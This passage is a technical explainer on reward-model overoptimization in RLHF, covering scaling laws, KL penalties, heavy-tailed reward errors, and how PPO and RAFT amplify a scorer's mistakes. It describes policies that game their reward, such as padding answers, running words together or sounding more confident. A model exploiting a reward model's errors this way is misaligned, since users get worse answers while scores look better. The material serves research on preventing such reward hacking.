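Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, so a good fit on the original curves is weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has better support because they chose it using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000 well. The PPO formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried with a finite slope fitted worse or needed another coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy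 reward.

### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, true quality fell later and less sharply. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Under PPO, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ constant across all sizes and explain the differences by $b$ alone, which shrank as the reward model grew. Small and large reward models therefore gave similar improvements early in a PPO run, but the improvement lasted longer with larger ones.

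More comparisons also raised the gold reward, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly improved on guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes reduced it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The models were therefore limited by the amount of data rather than the number of training steps. Larger reward models didn't need many fewer comparisons than small ones to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues caution that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be a quirk of the setup.

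Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one found the reward model's errors sooner, though a more capable policy might be expected to. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were far weaker than current ones.

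Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty coefficients and found that the gold reward depended on the policy's KL distance from its starting point, whatever the coefficient. For example, if a run without a penalty passes 20 nats on its way to 100, and a run with a penalty settles at 20, the gold reward at 20 nats would be the same in both. The penalty acted like early stopping and didn't lead the policy to better responses at a given distance.

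The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance, so penalized runs looked better than they were. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They also had some evidence that the result is sensitive to training settings, so it doesn't show that KL penalties are useless in general. A penalty that stops a run near the peak gold reward is still valuable to a developer who can't measure that reward. But the developer has to choose the penalty coefficient β well, and the experiment doesn't show how to do so without gold scores.

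### Why KL cannot compare PPO with best-of-n

The illustrative peaks above were at 4 nats for best-of-n and 20 for PPO, and the real curves differ in the same direction. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both in raising the gold reward and in lowering it. With a limit of 10 nats, best-of-n could search through 60,000 responses, while a PPO run could reach the limit when it had barely begun to exploit the reward model.

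Part of the reason is that KL counts every change to the policy, including changes that have nothing to do with reward. Suppose a policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the reward model scores both the same. If training happens to make the policy always write "Sure", that adds 0.69 nats, more than half the total KL of best-of-8, without changing the learned or the true reward. Best-of-n doesn't drift like this, because it changes the distribution of responses only through their scores. PPO builds each update on the last, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL.

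Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a useful measure of optimization within one algorithm but not between algorithms. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, PPO and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it peaked higher. A fair test of RAFT against PPO therefore has to compare gold rewards at matched proxy rewards, or each method's best result, rather than gold rewards at matched KL.

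### Whether quality has to fall

Both laws describe the gold reward over a measured range, and extrapolating them without limit would send it towards minus infinity. An imperfect reward doesn't always make the gold reward rise and then fall. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the theory in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows for steady improvement, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery.

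For best-of-n, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show which property of the reward model decides between these shapes. Let $Q(u)$ be the average gold reward of responses at rank $u$, where $u$ is again the share of responses that score lower. The gold reward of best-of-n is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $nu^{n-1}$ concentrates at the top of the ranking. With 64 samples, nearly half of it lies in the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ can't have more turning points than $Q$. So if average quality rises with score throughout the ranking, more samples never lower the gold reward. If the gold reward peaks at some $n$ and then declines, average quality must fall somewhere as the score rises.

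The effect of strong optimization depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. The gold reward can keep rising if the errors are normally distributed, but heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally huge, eventually erase the whole gain. Gui and colleagues prove this for bounded gold rewards and errors unrelated to quality. They also find that Laplace errors, which are large more often than normal errors, give an intermediate result in which the gold reward levels off above its starting average.

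The gold reward can end up below its starting average if the reward model's errors are larger for bad responses. Suppose good and bad responses are equally common, with gold rewards of 1 and 0, and the errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 1 for good responses and 2 for bad ones. If the errors are normally distributed, a response with a score of 6 is about 1,500 times more likely to be bad than good. A long enough search for high scores will then return almost only bad responses, even though the reward model ranks most pairs correctly.

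In real data, Gui and colleagues seldom found a decline in true quality. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, on tasks where a program can check the answer. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, correctness did not clearly decline with any of four reward models when they were given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answer, correctness peaked at 4 samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

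This is reassuring about modest uses of best-of-n, but it doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which searched up to 60,000 responses with some very small reward models. A decline can also begin beyond the largest number of samples tested. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the gold reward was still rising at 512 samples under one type of heavy-tailed error, although in theory that error must eventually eliminate the gain. The results concern selection from a fixed policy. PPO and repeated rounds of RAFT change the policy, so they can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never give.

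### How much optimization the comparisons can support

The laws of Gao and colleagues must be refitted for each reward model, which requires gold scores. To estimate in advance how much optimization a dataset can support, a developer can use as a guide the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived for $M$ comparisons, $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$, where $D$ is the KL budget. The smaller of the budget $D$ and the data term $\log(1 + 2pM)$ sets the limit.

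The budget's part follows from a standard inequality. If a policy is at most $D$ nats from its starting point, the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most $D$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Choose $f = t(R - \mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward, $\mu$ its starting average and $t$ any positive number. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, this gives

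$$t \cdot \text{gain} \le D + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2D}/\sigma$, which minimizes the right-hand side, gives a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. This bound is linear in $d$, like the early part of the measured curves.

The amount of data limits how much the policy can improve. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. In the model, the data give no information about any other response, so the expected reward of each of those is just the average. At best, the policy can pick the response with the highest of about $2pM$ normally distributed rewards, and the expected value of that highest reward exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

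The two limits meet when $D$ is about $\log(2pM)$. Choosing the best of $n$ responses takes roughly $\log n$ nats, so this budget is just large enough to pick out the best response covered by the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting the KL budget grow with $\log(pM)$. Slower growth misses possible improvement, and faster growth risks overoptimization.

With $p = 1$ and 100,000 comparisons, the limits meet at 12 nats, and ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats. The advice describes growth with data but gives no usable number for a particular run. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, and if it were 0.01, the same comparisons would support 7.6 nats. Some of the nats can also come from changes unrelated to reward, as they do in PPO, and training would then need more nats for the same gain.

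The ceiling also helps explain why best-of-n seemed to use KL so efficiently compared with PPO. With a perfect reward model and normally distributed quality, the best of 32 responses averages $2.07\sigma$ above the mean, at a KL divergence of 2.5 nats. No method can gain more than $2.23\sigma$ at that divergence, so PPO could hardly have been more efficient.

To test the effect of dataset size, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family supplied the labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n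 reached with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts.

For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than the predicted curve when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the predicted curve fitted significantly better than all the others. The evidence is therefore strong that returns on data diminish very quickly, but weaker for the exact formula.

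The experiment increased $M$ by adding prompts, so it can't show whether extra comparisons on the same prompts would help as much. Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses to closely approximate the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. But they trained no policies and used no human labels, so nobody has yet confirmed the budget rule for PPO or RAFT. The rule also assumes a fixed set of comparisons, whereas developers can collect new ones between rounds of training.

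### The same curve without a numerical reward

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarization models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with Direct Preference Optimization and two related methods. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one from the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point, and runs with loose KL limits often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The PPO law fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, which is a reason not to give much weight to the difference between the two formulas.

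True quality can also rise and then fall when the reward model is a language model that compares two responses in words. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to measure quality as an Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses. The policy trained with one 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with a judge of the same size that gave its verdict immediately peaked at 961.

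The immediate judges led to higher peaks than the reasoning judges in seven of eight matched comparisons, even though the reasoning judges had agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy they trained. The gold judge learned from Reddit votes and agreed with them 79% of the time. A smaller follow-up with a different judge as the reference was inconclusive.

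## How PPO exploits a reward model's errors

PPO treats reward given in error the same as reward a response deserves. Following one scoring error through a single update shows how it affects the policy's weights.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a reward model's error. A user asks for a recipe for Kleicha, an Iraqi dish. One response asks for more details about the meal, and the other wrongly calls Kleicha a kind of porridge and refers the user to an article. The dataset labels the first response as better, but the reward model gave the second a higher score.

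Suppose, for illustration, that the reward model gives the porridge answer a score of 1 when it should be 0, and gives every other answer 0. Suppose also that the policy starts out giving the porridge answer once in a thousand tries.

### One error in one update

The policy first writes a response to each prompt in a batch. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, with 512 responses per batch and a million in a full run. A type of response that appears once in a thousand tries would appear about a thousand times in such a run, giving PPO many chances to learn from it.

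The reward model then scores each finished response, and the whole error enters here.

Next, PPO spreads the KL penalty over the tokens. Each token $y_t$ receives a deduction, and the last token, at position $T$, also receives the score:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

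Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, as does *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). The deductions for a response add up to $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely it has become. The porridge answer started at 0.1%, so it can become at most 1,000 times more likely, and its total deduction can't exceed $0.05 \times \log 1000$, or about 0.35 points. The error adds a full point, so at this setting the penalty can't cancel it, even if the policy ends up giving the porridge answer every time.

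PPO then works out which tokens deserve the credit. Before each token, the value network predicts the total reward still to come, $V_t$. The surprise at a token is the reward it received plus any change in the prediction, and the token's advantage is a weighted sum of its own surprise and the later ones:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

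Huang and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.95$. If the value network predicts 0 throughout, and we ignore the small KL deductions, the undeserved point causes a prediction error only at the last token. That token gets an advantage of 1, the token 10 places earlier gets 0.60, and the one 50 places earlier gets 0.08. PPO therefore mostly reinforces the end of the answer, although the answer went wrong elsewhere.

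The value network also learns from these rewards. Once it has trained on enough porridge answers, its prediction jumps by about a point when the word "porridge" appears, and most of the advantage moves to that word. A more accurate value network makes exploitation more efficient because it identifies the token that causes the undeserved point.

Finally, PPO changes the policy's weights. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. PPO maximizes the average of

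$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest edge. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and a probability of 10% stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 12%. As Lambert explains, clipping removes a token's gradient only if its probability has already moved past the edge in the direction PPO wants. Otherwise, the push is proportional to the advantage.

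PPO usually makes several passes over a batch, then discards it and samples a new one from the updated policy. The porridge answer is now slightly more likely, so it appears more often and its probability is raised more often. Exploitation can therefore start slowly and speed up.

### Why the size and offset of scores matter

A reward model's training data don't determine its average score. Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four random seeds. The average score on validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, while the scores from a single model had a standard deviation of only about 1.4.

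Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the best policy, but it can affect training. Suppose the reward model scores every answer to cooking questions 3 points too high, and the value network doesn't yet predict this. Every cooking answer in the batch then has an inflated advantage, and PPO reinforces good and bad answers alike until the value network learns to predict the higher scores. Huang and colleagues start the value network as a copy of the reward model, so its predictions roughly match the level of the scores from the beginning.

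The level of the reward model's scores also matters when developers add rewards of their own. Huang and colleagues give a fixed score of −1 to any summary that has no end marker within the length limit, because the reward model's score is undefined without one. This works as a penalty only if finished summaries usually score above −1. In one of their examples, a finished summary from the SFT model scored −3.4, so it would have received a higher reward if left unfinished. To set the level, they shift the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0.

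The scale of the reward model's scores affects even the optimal policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by that constant. A value of $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the scores. The scores from Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model had a spread about 40% larger than those from their 2.8-billion-parameter model, so the same $\beta$ of 0.05 restrained the policy less.

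Large scores can also destabilize training. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that large scores make returns more variable and so harder for the value network to predict. Poor predictions then lead to excessive advantages and overly aggressive updates. Consistent with this hypothesis, the value network's loss was steadier when they limited the reward to a fixed range.

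Many implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. This keeps the updates similar in size, but it doesn't restore the balance between the score and the KL penalty, because PPO has already combined the two.

### Where the updates lead

The exponential formula for the best policy under the KL-penalized objective has a short proof. For a single prompt, the objective is

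$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Define a candidate policy, with a constant $Z$ that makes its probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities:

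$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

For the porridge answer, with a reference probability of 0.1% and an advantage of 1 point over every other response, the best policy's probability is

$$\pi^*(\text{porridge}) = \frac{0.001\, e^{1/\beta}}{0.999 + 0.001\, e^{1/\beta}}.$$

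| β | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Probability of the porridge answer | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 6.9 |

The probability of the mistaken answer passes 50% when $\beta$ falls below about 0.14. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.2$ it would turn an occasional mistake into the policy's usual answer.

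A $\beta$ of 0.5 keeps improvements rare as well as the mistake. If one response in a thousand were truly 1 point better than the rest, the best policy would still give it only 0.7% of the time. The right setting therefore depends on how far developers can trust the scores. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that lowering $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.0325 helped with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones. The larger models may have been more reliable, but the developers didn't normalize the rewards, so differences in score size could also have contributed.

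These are the probabilities at the optimum, which a real run may not reach because PPO makes a limited number of small updates, and each update changes weights that the policy uses for every prompt.

### What clipping and the KL penalty limit

Clipping is meant to limit how far the policy moves on one batch. It measures change from the policy that generated the batch, so the limit resets with each new batch. If a token's probability rose by 20% on each batch, it would go from 0.1% to 96% in 38 batches. A full run by Huang and colleagues has about 1,950 batches.

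Even within one batch, the limit is loose because it applies to each token separately. If each token in a 50-token response became 20% more likely, the whole response would become about 9,100 times more likely.

The band isn't a hard boundary either. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further out, but it doesn't pull the ratio back, and updates for other tokens can keep pushing it outwards. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that a step can go arbitrarily far past the band. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that limiting the ratios isn't enough to limit the KL divergence. One reason is that PPO computes the ratio only for sampled tokens, while the probability of a token that wasn't sampled can fall to almost zero. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) notes that bounded ratios limit total variation, a different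 measure of change, but only if they stay bounded during training.

In practice, a small learning rate may be much of what keeps successive policies close together. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports training on eight simulated robot tasks with and without clipping. When the learning rate was small, successive policies stayed close together even without clipping. The experiments did not use language models, but the same reasoning applies, because small changes in the weights usually produce small changes in the policy. Many small steps in the same direction can still add up to a large change in the policy.

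The KL penalty measures total drift, since the reference model never changes. But it only subtracts from the reward in proportion to that drift, so a high enough score can outweigh it. Huang and colleagues had two runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy that ended about 50 and 85 nats from the starting model, despite clipping and a $\beta$ of 0.05. At 85 nats, the average deduction is 4.25 points. Even after the deduction, the total reward was higher than in their other runs. GPT-3.5, which they used as a judge, preferred these policies' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

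A stronger penalty usually helps. When Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for two passes over the data, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but raised the policy's win rate against the SFT model. The policy with the stronger penalty may have moved less from its starting point, which would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted like early stopping.

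Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of restraining PPO and found that only penalizing KL divergence or a drop in entropy (how varied the policy's outputs are) kept training stable for long. Without enough restraint, the reward rose and the training loss looked healthy, but the responses became uniformly longer and neither people nor GPT-4 judged them better.

### Longer answers for higher scores

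Length is the best-documented example of a feature that reward models overvalue and PPO exploits. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with artificially generated preferences.

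To separate the effect of length from PPO's other effects, one study grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. If PPO had only made responses longer, the average reward would have risen overall but not within the groups.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
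| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among responses of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with a KL penalty three times as strong | 15% | 57% | 19% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain came from longer answers. The estimate that 2% came from other changes is shaky, since few answers from before and after PPO were of similar length. Singhal and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens, and length still accounted for 85% of the gain. On Stack, length accounted for less of the gain, probably in part because the answers were already near the length limit.

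The stronger KL penalty made PPO optimize the reward less, but didn't consistently direct it towards better content. It reduced the total gain on WebGPT from 0.82 to 0.20, and most of the remaining gain still came from length. On RLCD, the share due to length increased.

The comparisons favoured longer responses only slightly. Always choosing the longer response would match the WebGPT labels 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same WebGPT question had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues attributed this to training, in which the reward models had low confidence on most pairs and learned to rank confidently mostly those in which the longer response won. When the models confidently contradicted the labels, they had usually scored the longer response higher.

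Some of this gain could be real, since longer answers may be better. Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of optimizing for length alone by replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The resulting policies beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained by ordinary PPO, with a learned reward model, beat it in 58%, 58% and 63%.

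The judges in these comparisons were language models, and any preference they have for long answers can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer responses than the formula did, 141 tokens on average against 118, but won only 48% of comparisons. The formula also worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers with more descriptive text instead.

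More recent work, mostly using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), finds the same problem with newer models. GRPO is a relative of PPO that replaces the value network with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to account for length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. So a large improvement doesn't require longer answers, even though ordinary training produces them.

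Length may be only one of several features the policy can exploit. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. When they penalized each token, responses became shorter but expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have missed these problems.

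### When errors have heavy tails

The porridge answer was overrated by a single point. A KL penalty faces a worse problem when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and ask what happens when the error is *heavy-tailed*. This means that large errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential decay. For an error $X$, the condition is

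$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Under this condition, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. It does so by giving hugely overrated responses very occasionally. Suppose a policy gives responses with a score of about $s$ a fraction $1/s$ of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model. This adds about 1 point to its average reward, whatever $s$ is. If the reference model gives such responses with probability $q$, the KL cost is roughly

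$$\frac{1}{s} \log \frac{1/s}{q}.$$

With a heavy tail such as $q = 1/s^2$, the KL divergence needed to gain the extra point is $(\log s)/s$, which falls toward zero as $s$ grows. It is about 0.007 nats for a score of 1,000 and 0.000014 nats for a score of a million. With a light tail such as $q = e^{-s}$, it is 0.99 nats for a score of 1,000 and never becomes negligible.

The exponential formula for the best policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its constant $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, and that average is infinite for every $\beta$, so raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ doesn't solve the problem.

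If true quality has light tails, a policy very close to the reference model has almost the same average quality, even as its proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's true quality without limit.

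Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They measured the distribution of scores because they couldn't observe the errors directly. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

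Sampling can miss very rare responses, so they also searched for strings that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring string got only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary responses, and Llama would almost never have produced it. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These results suggest that the two models don't meet the condition, but they are weak evidence about other reward models, including much larger ones.

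Strictly speaking, no language model's reward can be heavy-tailed, because there are only finitely many responses of limited length. The theorem still matters in practice if scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. The theorem shows only that bad policies with a high reward exist, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would necessarily find them. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out catastrophic Goodhart, and some developers reshape rewards this way.

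Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimize. The theorem that suggests they do assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. For example, the assumption fails when padding an answer raises its score but makes it worse.

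## How RAFT exploits a reward model's errors

RAFT uses only the ranking of responses, so a reward error of 10 points does no more harm than an error of 1 point if either is enough to rank a response first. But RAFT can still make a rare error common within a few rounds, because each round samples from a policy trained on the top-ranked responses from earlier rounds.

### The algorithm

Dong and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. Each round of RAFT then went as follows:

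1. Draw a batch of 2,048 prompts.
2. Sample K responses to each prompt from the current policy, with K set to 8, 16 or 32. The sampling temperature, which controls how often the policy picks less likely tokens, was between 0.7 and 1.
3. Score the responses with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt. These 2,048 winners form the filtered dataset.
4. Fine-tune the current policy on the filtered dataset for two passes, exactly as in SFT.
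5. Start again with the updated policy, and stop when the reward no longer rises. This took 15 to 18 rounds with K = 8, and 10 to 12 with the larger values.

With K = 32, one round produces 65,536 responses and discards all but 2,048 of them.

The ranking in step 3 is *local*, since RAFT compares each response only with others to the same prompt. Dong and colleagues also describe a *global* ranking, in which the policy generates one response to each prompt and RAFT keeps the top 1/K of the whole batch. They call this more sample-efficient, but they mainly used local ranking because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts. Global ranking can therefore fill the filtered dataset with both good and bad answers to whichever prompts get high scores.

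Developers can also subtract the KL deduction, with its coefficient $\beta$, from each score before ranking. In the first round, the current policy is the reference model, so the deduction is zero for every response. In later rounds, it lowers the scores of responses that have become more common. Suppose a flaw adds 1 point to the score of otherwise equal responses. Flawed responses rank higher until their odds have risen by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. If they start at 0.1% of responses and $\beta$ is 0.1, they reach that point at 96%, the same share as in the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. With a $\beta$ of 0.005, the deduction puts no practical limit on their share.

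Dong and colleagues found that, with K = 8, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 lowered the final proxy reward from 2.14 to 2.03 and kept the policy closer to its starting point, while fluency and diversity hardly changed. They didn't report whether the penalty restrains a spurious feature.

### How selection multiplies a flaw

Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's responses contain a spurious feature, and that a response with the feature always beats one without it. A flawless response then wins only if all K candidates are flawless, which has probability $(1-p)^K$. If fine-tuning copies the winners exactly, this is also the share of flawless responses after the first round. The second round raises it to the power K again, and after $t$ rounds the flawed share is

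$$p_t = 1 - (1-p)^{K^t}.$$

The table starts with a flaw in one response out of a thousand.

| Rounds | Flawed share, K = 8 | Flawed share, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 64% |
| 3 | 40% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 98% | nearly 100% |

While the flaw is rare, each round of RAFT multiplies the share of flawed responses by about K. With K = 32, a developer who looked at a hundred winners after the first round would find about three flawed ones and might dismiss them as noise. Two rounds later, almost all the winners would be flawed.

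The exponent $K^t$ follows from a general property of repeated best-of-N sampling. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that best-of-N sampling from a policy that is already best-of-N amounts to best-of-N² sampling from the original policy, and that M repetitions give best-of-N^M. Three exact rounds with K = 32 therefore amount to picking the best of 32,768 responses from the starting policy, more than half as many as in the largest search by Gao and colleagues.

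Sessa and colleagues also connect selection to the KL penalty. If the policy rarely gives the same response twice, best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response that outscores a share $u$ of the others by $N u^{N-1}$, or equivalently $N e^{(N-1)\log u}$. This has the same form as the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, with $\log u$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. One exact round with K = 32 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.03, and three rounds correspond to about 0.00003. The implied KL penalty weakens about 32-fold with each additional round, even though the developer hasn't changed any setting. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N will eventually cause overoptimization, and the effective N after $t$ rounds, $K^t$, grows exponentially.

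### What slows the spread

The formula describes the worst case, and real runs break its assumptions in several ways.

Fine-tuning doesn't make the policy reproduce the selected responses exactly. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of best-of-N distillation makes a policy only as good as best-of-N from the starting policy. Dong and colleagues' policy did not reach that level even after a full run. With K = 32 and a temperature of 1, the best of 32 responses from the starting policy averaged a proxy reward of 3.43, but the final policy averaged only 2.29.

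Slower copying delays the flaw's spread but doesn't stop it. Suppose each round moves the policy's share of flawed responses only a tenth of the way toward the share among the winners. With K = 32, the policy's share then goes from 0.1% to 0.4%, 1.6% and 5.4% in the first three rounds, and passes half in the tenth. Dong and colleagues' runs with K = 32 lasted about ten rounds. If the flaw is a simple surface feature, the policy may also learn it more easily than whatever else made the winners score well. The flaw would then spread faster than one would expect from the average reward.

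A flawed response may also not be selected. With K = 32, a response that outscores 99% of the others becomes 23 times as common in the first round, but one that outscores 90% becomes only 1.2 times as common. The second response would almost disappear in the next round, when the other responses would score much higher. Repeated selection therefore mainly amplifies errors that put responses at the very top of the ranking.

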